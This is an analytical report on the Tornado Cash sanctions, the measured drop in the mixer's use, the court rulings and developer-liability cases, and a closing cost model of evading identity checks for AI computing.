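On 8 August 2022, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash on its list of blocked persons. U.S. Treasury (2022) said that criminals had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, North Korean state hackers. The $7 billion seems to be most of the money that had ever passed through the mixer, regardless of who sent it. The three thefts named in the announcement total about $559 million, and Blockworks reported a Chainalysis estimate that 10.5 percent of the funds were stolen. The share was higher just before the sanctions, when thieves were moving the proceeds of one large hack.

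OFAC had sanctioned another mixer in May 2022, but a company ran that one. This time, according to Willett, OFAC listed a website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. At least twenty of the contracts were immutable. Americans now needed a licence to deal with any of them, even to use the pools for lawful purposes. In September the Treasury clarified that people could still work with the published code as long as they didn't use it to make transactions, and that users with money stuck in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it.

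The ban could not stop the contracts, but many businesses that stood between users and the contracts obeyed it:

| Layer | What users need it for | What happened | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Making deposits and withdrawals without technical knowledge | It went offline | Using a copy of the site or instructing the contracts directly |
| Code host (GitHub) | Finding and improving the published code | GitHub removed the code and suspended developers' accounts, then restored the code in September 2022 | Using copies of the code stored elsewhere |
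| Node providers (such as Infura and Alchemy) | Passing a wallet's instructions to the blockchain | They blocked requests to the listed contracts | Switching provider or running one's own node |
| Stablecoin issuer (Circle) | Mixing digital dollars instead of Ether | Circle froze about $75,000 of its coins at listed addresses | Nothing, for the frozen coins |
| Exchanges | Turning coins into ordinary money | Some blocked transactions that involved the listed addresses | Using a less careful exchange or broker |
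| Block builders | Getting a transaction into a block | They split, and most large ones refused from late August 2023 | Waiting for a willing builder |
| Validators | Adding the block to the blockchain | They split, but none rejected blocks that others had proposed | Waiting for a willing validator |

Circle's freeze was the only measure in the table that users could not get around. The others made the mixer harder to use, which put off many people. The developers had already tried a weaker measure, screening out wallets on the sanctions list at the website. U.S. Treasury (2023) accused them of knowing that this filter would be easy to evade. A thief could move the coins to an unlisted wallet first, or avoid the website.

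### Why one willing block producer is enough

Ethereum adds a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds. The network randomly picks one validator, a participant who has put up a deposit of Ether, to propose each block. Most validators take a ready-made block from a specialist called a builder, who selects and orders the transactions. The validator learns who built the block and how much it pays, but not what is in it. The other validators check that the block follows the network's rules, which include nothing about sanctions.

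A transaction that one builder leaves out stays in a public queue, and the next builder can include it. Once one builder includes it and the network accepts the block, the transaction is as permanent as any other. Refusals therefore only cause delay. If willing builders produce one block in ten, a Tornado Cash user will wait ten blocks on average, or two minutes, with about a one in 200 chance of waiting more than ten minutes. If they produce only one in a hundred, the average wait is 20 minutes, which is still short for someone laundering money.

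To stop the transactions completely, enough validators to outvote the rest would have to reject any block that contained one. If validators disagreed, the blockchain would split. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Swiss National Bank and a technology company, followed the mixer on Ethereum until December 2023 and found no attempt to reject blocks this way. Twelve builders produced 79 percent of the blocks in the study. Several of the large builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions in the first year after the designation. Earlier research cited in the study had found that such transactions were delayed by only seconds.

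On 17 August 2023, a federal court in Texas ruled that the sanctions were lawful, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including the transactions. Of the transactions that large builders still included, nearly all went through one firm, Titan Builder, which had produced 10.6 percent of blocks since February. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that legal clarity made the builders cooperate. The timing is consistent with this, but prosecutors also announced charges against Storm and Semenov on 23 August, and the study can't separate the effect of the ruling from that of the charges.

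The withdrawal of so many builders did little to reduce the flow of transactions. About one block in a hundred contained a Tornado Cash transaction. After the ruling, this share fell by 0.18 percentage points across all builders, but by 0.79 points excluding Titan and a smaller firm. Most of the transactions had evidently moved to the builders who would still take them. The economists call this arrangement fragile because the mixer had come to rely heavily on one company. But anyone can become a builder, so pressure on Titan would work only if nobody took its place.

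Money doesn't seem to explain why some builders and validators kept including Tornado Cash transactions, since blocks with those transactions earned as much as 23 percent less in fees than other blocks. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the motive was philosophical. Inertia may also explain some of it, because a builder has to add a filter to exclude the transactions.

### How far use fell

Every study finds a steep drop in use, although the figures range from 68 to more than 90 percent. Journalists most often quote the lowest figure, which Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports as a 68 percent fall in inflows during the 30 days after the designation. According to FXStreet's *Sanctions couldn't pull the plug on Tornado Cash* (2023), daily inflows had at times reached nearly $25 million in the month before the designation and then dropped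 below $5 million. CryptoPotato's *Chainalysis Data Reveals 93% Drop in Tornado Cash Inflows Post-Sanctions* reports a later Chainalysis figure, a 93 percent drop in monthly inflows from their average before the designation.

TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* reports that Tornado Cash took in $2.8 billion between February and July 2022 and $425 million in the same months of 2023. Comparing the same months accounts for seasonal swings but not for changes in the price of Ether.

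The two academic studies count transactions, so the price of Ether doesn't distort their results. Brownworth and colleagues used Ethereum's public ledger to compare weekly averages before the designation, starting in January 2020, with those after it, ending in December 2023. Deposits fell from 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses making a deposit fell from about 297 a week to about 70. One person can use several addresses, but a drop this large is hard to explain without a loss of new users. The designation also came as a surprise. The price of the token that lets holders vote on some of the mixer's optional features reached a local peak the day before, then fell 60 percent within days.

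Cristodaro and colleagues extended the count to June 2025 and to two more blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. They report that Tornado Cash transactions on all three blockchains fell by more than 90 percent within a month. They suggest that American rules affected the other two blockchains because all three use the same wallet software, and its makers built in one set of restrictions.

| Source | What it counts | Periods compared | Change |
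|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, as reported by Blockworks | Dollar value of deposits | 30 days before and after | −68% |
| TRM Labs | Dollar value of deposits | February–July 2022 and 2023 | −85% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly deposits on Ethereum | January 2020–August 2022 and August 2022–December 2023 | −74% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains | Before the designation and one month after | More than −90% |

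The 90 percent figure is probably too high for Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the mixer averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week there before the sanctions, but their table lists only 201,751 Ethereum deposits in total. Even if all of them had come before August 2022, the average would have been about 1,500 a week. The higher number looks like a peak, which would make the fall seem steeper than it was. The two datasets otherwise agree well. Subtracting the deposits that the first study counted up to December 2023 leaves roughly 250 a week from then until June 2025, or about a fifth of the average before the sanctions.

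None of these studies has a good comparison group. Cryptocurrency prices were falling in 2022, so some of the decline in use over the following year would probably have happened without the sanctions. The sudden drop in the week of the designation is better evidence that the sanctions had an effect than any long-run average. The academic studies also counted only the official contracts, so users who moved to a copy of the program or another mixer look the same as users who stopped mixing.

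### Why the pools stayed full

Brownworth and colleagues also report that the balances of most pools recovered and even passed their earlier levels. This is consistent with the collapse in use, because a pool's balance depends on the deposits left in it, not on how many people deposit and withdraw. A pool with 100 deposits and 100 withdrawals a week stays the same size, and so does a pool with ten of each. After the designation, far fewer people used the mixer, but some of those who did left their coins there.

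The recovery was also uneven across the pools. On average, the 0.1-Ether pool held 1,538 more deposits after the designation than before, the 1-Ether pool 575 more and the 10-Ether pool 163 more, but the 100-Ether pool held 43 fewer. Because those 43 deposits were worth 100 Ether each, the four pools together held about 2,000 Ether less.

The starting date also affects the result. The economists compared the later period with an average that goes back to January 2020, when the pools were still filling up. The pools look worse off when the count starts on the day of the designation. From then to the end of 2023, withdrawals exceeded deposits by an average of 34 a week, a net loss of roughly 2,500 deposits.

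Cristodaro and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion. They write that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 Ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking even after the sanctions ended. But in their table, deposits exceed withdrawals by about 148,000 Ether as of June 2025, more than twice the balance a two-thirds loss would have left. Either the pools refilled after early 2024 or the earlier loss was smaller than the text says. On Polygon, the largest pool emptied completely, after 31 deposits and 31 withdrawals.

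The balance is only a rough guide to privacy. The contract does not show which deposit a withdrawal has used up, so old deposits still provide cover after their owners have taken the money out. Someone who deposits a small sum and waits for months can still hide among tens of thousands of others. A thief in a hurry has less cover, because investigators look first at deposits and withdrawals made close together in time, and there are now far fewer of those. The fall in weekly use therefore hurts large and fast users most, while the size of the pools matters more to patient ones.

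### Can the law block something that nobody owns?

Six users of the mixer sued the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. They lost in the trial court in August 2023 and won on appeal in November 2024. Willett's opinion for the appeal court in *Van Loon* was based on the word "property" in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The law lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the court asked whether an immutable smart contract is property.

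The court concluded that the immutable pools could not be property. Property, in its ordinary meaning, is something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep other people from using it. Nobody can keep anyone from using the pools. The court noted that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money with the sanctions in place.

The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, since its regulations define property to include both, "of any nature whatsoever". The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone who puts in a coin. The appeal court replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it. A contract needs at least two parties, and an immutable pool has only code behind it. The court also decided that the pools were not a service, which it took to mean human effort, but a tool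 that people use to provide one.

The Treasury also pointed out that some people earn money from the mixer. Relayers pay a fee to people who have locked up their voting tokens. But the fee passes through a separate contract that people can still change, and the court found no evidence that any foreigner had received it. The court treated the earnings as irrelevant to whether anyone could own the pools.

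The ruling is narrow. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) points out that it binds only the courts of one circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and protects only immutable contracts. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an organization that the Treasury could sanction. Many other decentralized systems run on software that can still be changed, and BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* argues that the court's reasoning would not cover them. Developers who want to avoid such sanctions therefore have a reason to give up all control of their software, which also leaves them unable to fix faults or shut out criminals.

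Willett acknowledged that uncontrollable software can do harm and said that only Congress could extend the law to cover such software. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* calls the resulting gap the "Tornado Cash loophole" and criticizes proposed legislation for leaving it open.

The court was right that North Korea could still use the pools, as the sanctions never took away anyone's ability to withdraw. But the sanctions drove away many other users, and the smaller crowd made the mixer less useful to the people the Treasury was trying to stop. The court did not need to consider this effect because it was deciding whether the Treasury had the legal power to impose the ban, not whether the ban worked.

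### The delisting and use since

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, almost four months after the ruling, and described the removal as its own choice. In the announcement, reproduced by the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, the Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues". Semenov remained under sanctions for allegedly helping North Korea. Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the administration "remains deeply concerned" about North Korean hacking and money laundering. Although Tornado Cash was already off the list, the trial court in Texas declared its designation unlawful in April and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

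People had kept using the mixer throughout the sanctions. It handled an average of about $470 million a month in early 2022, and TRM Labs' figures imply $71 million a month in early 2023. SC Media reports a Chainalysis estimate of about $100 million a month in 2024, while the sanctions were still in force. The price of Ether had also risen considerably since early 2023, so the number of coins may not have grown.

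Cristodaro and colleagues found no clear rise in deposits, withdrawals or new users in the three months after the delisting. Fear of prosecution was probably not the only thing keeping people away. Storm was still awaiting trial, but many exchanges also remained suspicious of coins from the mixer, and people had had two and a half years to find alternatives. A mixer with fewer users also offers less privacy, so it can't easily win back the users it lost. Three months is a short period, however, and a count of transactions would miss a few new users with very large sums.

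### Which users left and which stayed

Lawful use fell more sharply than illicit use. TRM Labs found that illicit volume fell by about 77 percent while total volume fell by about 85 percent, so lawful volume must have fallen by more than 85 percent. One of the people who sued had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers, and another had started using it after a stranger connected his cryptocurrency to his home address. They did not oppose the Treasury's aims, but they had the most to lose by breaking the law.

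Criminals cut back too, but less. TRM Labs writes that their share of the remaining money nearly doubled, although its percentages imply a rise of about half. Chainalysis estimated that a quarter of the money coming in during 2024 was stolen, according to SC Media. These thieves had already committed a serious crime, so a sanctions violation added little to the punishment they faced. They did lose some of the cover that honest users had provided.

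North Korea's hackers mostly left Tornado Cash, even though American law could not reach them. TRM Labs reports that they switched to bitcoin mixers such as Sinbad. They had the largest sums to hide and so most needed other users' deposits to hide them among, which may explain why they moved when others stayed. In CryptoSlate's *Billions stolen, dozens arrested*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis says that money linked to North Korea was flowing through Tornado Cash again after the delisting. Enforcement had slowed North Korea but not stopped it, as was also the case after the Bybit theft.

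People with small sums were slower to stop using the mixer than those with large ones. On Ethereum, deposits to the 100-Ether pool almost disappeared after the designation, while deposits to the smaller pools declined more gradually. But the 100-Ether pool still held 87 percent of the mixer's Ether in June 2025. The ledger can't show whether these coins belong to thieves waiting for attention to fade, investors who value their privacy or people who have lost their secret numbers.

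The case of Garantex, a Russian exchange that OFAC sanctioned four months before Tornado Cash, suggests that the lack of an operator mattered less than who the users were. Garantex was a company with managers and customer accounts, so in principle it was much easier to control. Yet its average monthly inflows more than doubled after the sanctions, as Blockworks reports from the same Chainalysis study. Most of its customers were in Russia, where nobody enforced American sanctions. Tornado Cash had users around the world, many of whom also needed American exchanges, wallets and stablecoins and risked losing access to them if they ignored the sanctions.

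## Who can be held responsible when no company runs the system

While the Treasury was defending its ban on a program that nobody owned, prosecutors and regulators were looking for people to hold responsible. The candidates are the people who wrote the code, run the website, vote on changes, collect fees or can alter the program. One person often does several of these things, so it can be hard to tell which activity made that person liable.

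Under FATF's 2021 guidance, software can't be held responsible as a service provider, but a person with "control or sufficient influence" over a decentralized service can be, whatever the service is called. To identify that person, governments should look at who can set or change the program's parameters, who profits from it, and who has a continuing relationship with its users, even if that person acts through a smart contract or a vote. If nobody qualifies, FATF suggests that a government could require a regulated company to take part in the service. The guidance doesn't specify how much influence is sufficient or what share of the votes would count.

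Few countries have put the test into practice. About half of the jurisdictions that respond to FATF's surveys say that some decentralized services need a licence, but most of those have not yet identified one that does. Most of what we know about who is held responsible therefore comes from court cases and settlements, mainly American ones.

### The authors of Tornado Cash

Prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm and Roman Semenov in August 2023, and Storm went on trial in July 2025. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) lists three conspiracy charges: conspiracy to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate the sanctions law. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed business charge and could not agree on the other two.

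The name of that offence is misleading. Prosecutors first accused Storm both of running a money transmitter that was not registered with the government and of moving money that he knew came from crime. They dropped the first accusation in May 2025, after the Justice Department told its lawyers to stop charging cryptocurrency businesses with regulatory violations they had not committed knowingly. The jury therefore never decided whether Storm should have registered, which would have brought a duty to check customers. It convicted him over money he knew was criminal, so the verdict does not make software developers obliged parties.

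Storm could not control the pools once they became immutable in 2020, but he and his colleagues still ran the website most people used to reach them. They also helped set up a system that required relayers to lock up voting tokens to be listed on the site. Prosecutors put Storm's profits at about $12 million, largely from selling his own tokens. The defence replied that no check on the website would have kept North Korean hackers away from the contracts, which is probably true but doesn't explain why he kept running the website.

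Judge Katherine Polk Failla had refused to dismiss the case in September 2024, ruling that a person can transmit money under the criminal statute without controlling it. In September 2025, Storm asked her to acquit him despite the verdict. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that she heard argument in April 2026 and had not ruled by late August, when she set a retrial on the two undecided counts for 26 April 2027. Those counts carry up to 40 years in prison. Storm also still awaits sentencing on his existing conviction, which could bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the DeFi Education Fund.

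Storm's lawyers have a new argument based on a case in which the Supreme Court declined to hold the internet provider Cox responsible for customers who pirated music. The comparison helps Storm in that both cases concern a general service that some people abused. It is weaker on intent, because Cox was a civil copyright case and Storm's jury found he had joined a criminal agreement.

Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that a prosecutor at the April hearing seemed to suggest that anyone whose funds were mixed with criminal funds might also be liable. That would extend the theory of liability from the people who ran the mixer to the honest users whose deposits made it work.

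In May 2024, a Dutch court had already gone further than the New York jury by convicting Alexey Pertsev, another of the developers, of laundering about $1.2 billion. It sentenced him to five years and four months in prison and confiscated a Porsche and cryptocurrency worth about €1.9 million. Pertsev argued that he had made a tool and could not stop criminals from using it. The court held that Tornado Cash itself concealed the money's origins, as its developers had designed it to, and that they had built in no serious barrier to abuse even though they knew thieves were using it. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left detention under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

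In *Van Loon*, the Treasury could not sanction the pools because they were immutable, whereas the Dutch court treated immutability as a choice the developers were responsible for. A developer who gives up control may therefore escape the law in one country but strengthen the case against himself in another.

### Samourai Wallet and the server in the middle

Samourai Wallet was a bitcoin wallet app with a built-in mixer called Whirlpool. A server run by the company grouped users who wanted to mix the same amount, and each user signed the joint transaction with their own key. The server could decide which users to match, but it could not take or redirect their coins. A second feature, Ricochet, added extra steps between sender and recipient to make payments harder to trace.

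American authorities arrested the two founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, in April 2024. Both pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that they knew handled criminal proceeds. They admitted that the service had handled more than $237 million of these proceeds, and they had earned over $6 million in fees. Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four. Prosecutors had unusually direct evidence of intent because the founders had promoted the service to criminals, in Hill's case on a darknet forum.

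Samourai never held customers' money, so the case shows that avoiding custody doesn't guarantee safety from prosecution. It doesn't settle whether a transmitter must control what it transmits, because the founders pleaded guilty before the judge had ruled on that argument. Liability is simpler when a mixer does take custody. Roman Sterlingov's customers sent their bitcoin to his service, Bitcoin Fog, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeal court upheld his conviction in September 2026. The dispute was over venue and whether the forensic evidence tied him to the mixer.

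### Free speech and fair notice

Defenders of these developers argue that source code is speech because people use it to explain ideas to each other, so a law against publishing it restricts expression. American courts have accepted this to a degree since the 1990s, when cryptographers challenged export controls on encryption software. Defenders also argue that if authors were liable for what strangers did with their published work, few would publish anything a criminal might find useful, including software that protects dissidents or hides a donor's name.

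But code also makes machines do things, and courts have given governments more freedom to regulate that function. In 2001 the appeals court that covers New York agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it. Failla followed this reasoning in Storm's case, finding that the prosecution concerned what the defendants had done with their code and the business they had built around it.

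Failla had dismissed a suit against a developer in August 2023, about a year before she ruled on Storm's case. Buyers of fraudulent coins had sued Uniswap Labs, which had developed Uniswap, the largest decentralized exchange. She compared their claim to holding the maker of a self-driving car liable because a passenger used it to rob a bank. The two decisions are compatible if the difference lies in knowledge and continued participation, but a developer reading them together would struggle to tell how much of either would make them legally responsible.

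The objection about fair notice is stronger. People are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids, and FinCEN's 2019 guidance seemed to reassure developers. It treated a person who runs an anonymizing service as a money transmitter, but not a person who only supplies anonymizing software. In August 2023, FinCEN staff told the Samourai prosecutors on a call that the company's lack of custody of users' funds strongly suggested it did not need to register. Prosecutors brought the charges anyway and disclosed the call only in 2025. They fairly described it as the informal view of individual employees, but a developer could reasonably have read the rules the same way FinCEN's staff did.

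The usual reply is that running a service differs from publishing code, and this distinction fits the American cases well. Samourai's founders operated a server and charged for it, and Storm helped to run a website. The lack of notice also matters less for someone who knows the money is stolen than for someone who overlooked a registration form. The distinction is harder to apply to maintenance. Most useful software needs bug fixes and a website where people can find it, and it isn't obvious when an author who provides these begins to run a service.

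### Websites that can refuse a visitor

Legal duties fall more naturally on the operator of a front end, who can turn people away. Regulators came to this conclusion early. In 2018 the SEC reached a settlement with Zachary Coburn, the founder of EtherDelta, an exchange that settled trades through a smart contract. Coburn had written the contract, but he had also run the website that displayed the orders and taken a fee on trades. He paid about $388,000 in total.

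Uniswap Labs removed about a hundred coins from its website's menus in July 2021, when regulators were asking about coins that tracked share prices. In 2022 it began to block wallets from the site if TRM Labs had linked them to sanctions or theft, and a developer counted 253 blocked addresses that August. Neither step changed the contracts, so a blocked user could trade the same coins in the same pools through another website or a copy of Uniswap's own, whose code is public.

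The operator of a front end can be penalized for offering products that others created. In September 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, fined Uniswap Labs $175,000 because its website let Americans trade coins, issued by outsiders, that gave them leveraged bets on Ether and bitcoin. A year earlier the agency had settled with Opyn, a smaller company with its own derivatives protocol, for $250,000. Opyn had tried to keep Americans out by blocking their network addresses, but the CFTC considered this inadequate and also faulted the company for having no program to identify its customers. This is one of the few cases in which an American regulator has applied a KYC duty directly to a decentralized service.

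The most ambitious attempt to regulate front ends was a tax rule that the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service issued in December 2024. It treated the operators of trading websites and apps as brokers, like the firms that report their customers' share sales. The operators would have had to collect each customer's name, address and taxpayer number and report the proceeds of sales from 2027 onward. The rule left out the people who wrote the protocols and the validators who processed the transactions. The Treasury expected it to cover 650 to 875 businesses and up to 2.6 million taxpayers.

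Industry groups sued at once. They argued that a website that only helps users write instructions to a contract is no more a broker than the maker of a web browser, and that the rule would force such websites to build systems for collecting sensitive data they had never needed. They also expected users to move to foreign websites. Congress repealed the rule before it took effect, by 292 votes to 132 in the House and 70 to 28 in the Senate, and President Trump signed the repeal on 10 April 2025. Congressional estimators expected the repeal to reduce tax revenue by $3.9 billion over ten years. Because of the procedure Congress used, the tax authorities can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

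The repeal leaves open whether the rule would have worked. It would have produced records on people who used the popular websites, most of whom had no strong reason to hide. It would have done little about anyone willing to send instructions directly to a smart contract. That may be good enough for a tax authority, which wants to collect from many people, but it would be a poor result for an agency trying to stop one particular buyer.

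### People who vote

Many protocols issue tokens whose holders vote on changes to the software or on spending from a common fund. Such a group is called a decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. In August 2021 the company bZeroX, which ran a protocol for leveraged trading, handed control of it to a DAO that later took the name Ooki. Until then, the company held keys that let it alter the contracts or pause trading. One of its founders told the community that the transfer would help protect the project from regulators.

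The CFTC treated the transfer as a change of owner. In September 2022 it settled with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO itself on charges that included failing to identify its customers. The agency argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, like a club, and that anyone who voted with the tokens was a member. The DAO had no office where the agency could deliver the lawsuit, so the agency used the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. The judge accepted this as adequate notice.

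Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment that ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to take down its website. The decision is weak support for the CFTC's theory because no opponent tested it. One of the agency's commissioners had dissented from the lawsuit because it made people liable for voting, possibly even for voting to obey the law. The theory gives holders who want to avoid membership a reason to abstain, and if all the careful holders do so, careless ones will control the protocol.

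Voting power also gives token holders less control if the important contracts are immutable. In May 2023 an attacker got Tornado Cash's voters to approve a disguised change and gave himself more votes than everyone else combined. He could take tokens that holders had locked up to vote, but he could not move the deposits in the pools or make the pools require identification, and an honest majority could not have done so either.

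### Fees and the power to change the program

FATF's test also points to people who profit from a protocol without having written it. Tornado Cash's relayers, who submitted withdrawals for a fee, are an example. According to court documents reported by The Block, Chainalysis, the tracing company that helped the government build its case, worked as a relayer in 2022 and earned fees. Storm calls this a double standard, though a tracing company might have wanted the data that passes through a relayer, and he was on trial for much more than relaying. The example still shows that taking fees from a mixer has not been enough by itself to make someone a target.

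The power to change a program is better evidence of responsibility than income from it, because a person who can alter the contracts could add a check. This evidence is hard to use when many people share the power. THORChain's operators earned fees on the Bybit thieves' swaps, and their brief halt showed that they could stop trades together, but no single operator could have kept trading halted.

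### What Congress has and has not changed

Developers have asked Congress for protection that doesn't depend on who runs the Justice Department. The main proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026* (2026), would apply to "non-controlling" developers and providers, broadly those who can't move users' coins on their own. The bill went to the Banking Committee the day it was introduced in January 2026 and has not moved since, but its contents became part of the Clarity Act, a much larger bill on cryptocurrency markets. According to Galaxy's *CLARITY’s Combined Text Is Here. Now It Needs Votes*, the July 2026 version would not treat these developers and providers as money transmitters solely because they publish software or provide non-custodial services.

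Much would depend on the word "solely". It would protect an author who only posts code, but prosecutors could argue that it doesn't protect someone who also promotes the service to thieves. In *Regulating the Digital-Asset Marketplace and CLARITY* (2026), the National Sheriffs' Association told senators that services run largely by software carry risks, as do businesses that resemble traditional financial institutions. Software might one day do some of the checking, and the U.S. Senate's *Clarity Act* would have ordered a study of compliance tools built into blockchains, including those for sanctions screening and customer identification.

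The Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking up the bill on 15 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The vote is weak evidence about support for developers, because the bill ran to more than 600 pages and Democrats had other objections. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that opponents considered the rules too lenient on the industry, and Galaxy mentions weak limits on officials' own cryptocurrency dealings. EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026) reports that two House Democrats raised the possibility of a new version in 2027.

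For now, developers have to rely on Justice Department policy. In August 2025, two weeks after Storm's verdict, a senior official said the department would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralized software whose developers have no custody or control of users' assets. But the department has continued to pursue Storm, and a later administration could withdraw the promise.

### Did liability follow control and revenue?

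| Who | What they controlled | What they earned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | A share in running the website, but not the pools | About $12 million, according to prosecutors | Convicted on one count, with two to be retried |
| Pertsev | A share in developing and running the service, but not the pools | Voting tokens | Five years and four months; appealed |
| Samourai's founders | The app and the matching server, but not users' coins | Over $6 million in fees | Guilty pleas; five and four years |
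| Coburn (EtherDelta) | The website and its order book | Fees on trades | Settlement of about $388,000 |
| bZeroX and its founders | Keys that could change or pause the contracts | Fees from the protocol | Settlement of $250,000 |
| Ooki DAO | The same powers, by vote | Fees paid into a common fund | Default judgment of $643,542 |
| Uniswap Labs | The most popular website, but not the core contracts | A fee on some trades from late 2023 | Settlement of $175,000 |

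Everyone in the table did more than publish code. Each ran or could change some part of the system and stood to earn money from it. To that extent, liability followed control and revenue. But the control was often only over a website or server, and the defendant could not have stopped a determined user from reaching the contracts.

Penalties were most severe in the criminal cases, which were set apart by evidence that the defendants knew whose money they were helping to move. Samourai's founders went to prison, whereas Uniswap Labs, which had a far larger business, paid a small fine. Pertsev's conviction fits this pattern least well, because the Dutch court blamed him for how the pools worked after he had lost the power to change them. The Ooki judgment also fits poorly, because a holder with a few tokens could in theory share the liability without having had any real influence.

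These cases led to punishment more reliably than to identity checks. Whirlpool stopped when the authorities seized Samourai's server in April 2024, because users needed the server to find each other. Others copied the published code and started a replacement the following year. Tornado Cash's pools kept running and still accept deposits from anyone.

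## When evasion pays: a cost comparison of money, computing power and model weights

Punishing the people behind a mixer did not stop determined users from reaching its contracts. They stopped only if every remaining way in cost more than it was worth to them, and the same applies to people evading checks on AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of AI hardware, calls KYC for AI computing "a natural extension of its success in finance". This holds only if evaders face similar costs in both fields. A simple model can help compare those costs.

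### The cheapest remaining route

Economists since Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), have treated crime as a choice. People offend if they expect to gain more than they lose, counting the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Someone who wants to get past an identity check faces a similar choice among several routes:

cost of a route = price + disguise + (chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

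The price is what the user pays a seller. The cost of disguise includes extras such as a shell company. The loss may be a closed account, frozen coins or a prison sentence. The user picks the cheapest route and gives up only if that route costs more than the access is worth.

Here is an invented example in which access is worth $500 to the user:

| Route | Price | Disguise | Expected loss | Total |
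|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed identity | $100 | $50 | 20% of $500 = $100 | $250 |
| Reseller | $270 | $10 | 10% of $200 = $20 | $300 |
| Foreign provider | $380 | $50 | 5% of $400 = $20 | $450 |

Suppose a new check raises the cost of a borrowed identity to $1,000. The user switches to the reseller and pays only $50 more than before. A check on one route can't raise the user's cost by more than the difference between that route and the next cheapest. Shutting down the reseller adds another $150, but the user can still get access through the foreign provider. The user gives up only when the foreign provider also becomes at least $50 more expensive.

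A user who valued access at $275 would have given up after the first step. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a verified waiting period for every AI request above a set limit, reaches a similar condition. The proposal's burden on users grows in proportion to the number of requests, so it mainly deters people who make many low-value requests. It does not put rich and poor users on an equal footing.

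Tax havens offer a test of the gap rule, because governments closed some routes first and many of the others later. In 2009 the G20 countries threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied deposits in 13 havens and found that a treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Depositors mostly moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their home country. Two years after the crackdown began, the havens together held as much as before.

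Governments later began to exchange account information automatically. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, estimate that this closed about 70 percent of the offshore tax gap. The wider coverage probably explains only part of the improvement, because automatic exchange also raised the chance of getting caught. Under the 2009 treaties, a tax office had to ask about a specific person it already suspected. The United States made 894 requests under its tax treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less from automatic exchange, according to Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, which discusses the evidence from Denmark.

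The cheapest route can also become cheaper while the checks stay the same. Mavrellis (2023) told a House committee that professional money launderers may charge 10 to 15 percent, whereas Chinese brokers charge up to 6 percent or nothing. These brokers can charge so little because they profit from reselling the dollars to Chinese nationals who want to avoid their country's currency controls. The Senate Drug Caucus (2024) heard that such networks often offer a money-back guarantee as well. The broker then bears the risk of seizure and can spread it over many clients.

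### How the speed of detection multiplies the cost

Suppose a borrowed identity costs $30 and an AI vendor closes the account after $200 of use. The identity then adds 15 cents to every dollar of use. If the vendor closes the account after $100, the identity adds 30 cents. If it closes the account after $20, the identity adds $1.50, and the user pays two and a half times the official price. But if the vendor checks a passport only once, the user may get $30,000 of use from the same identity, which then adds a tenth of a cent per dollar.

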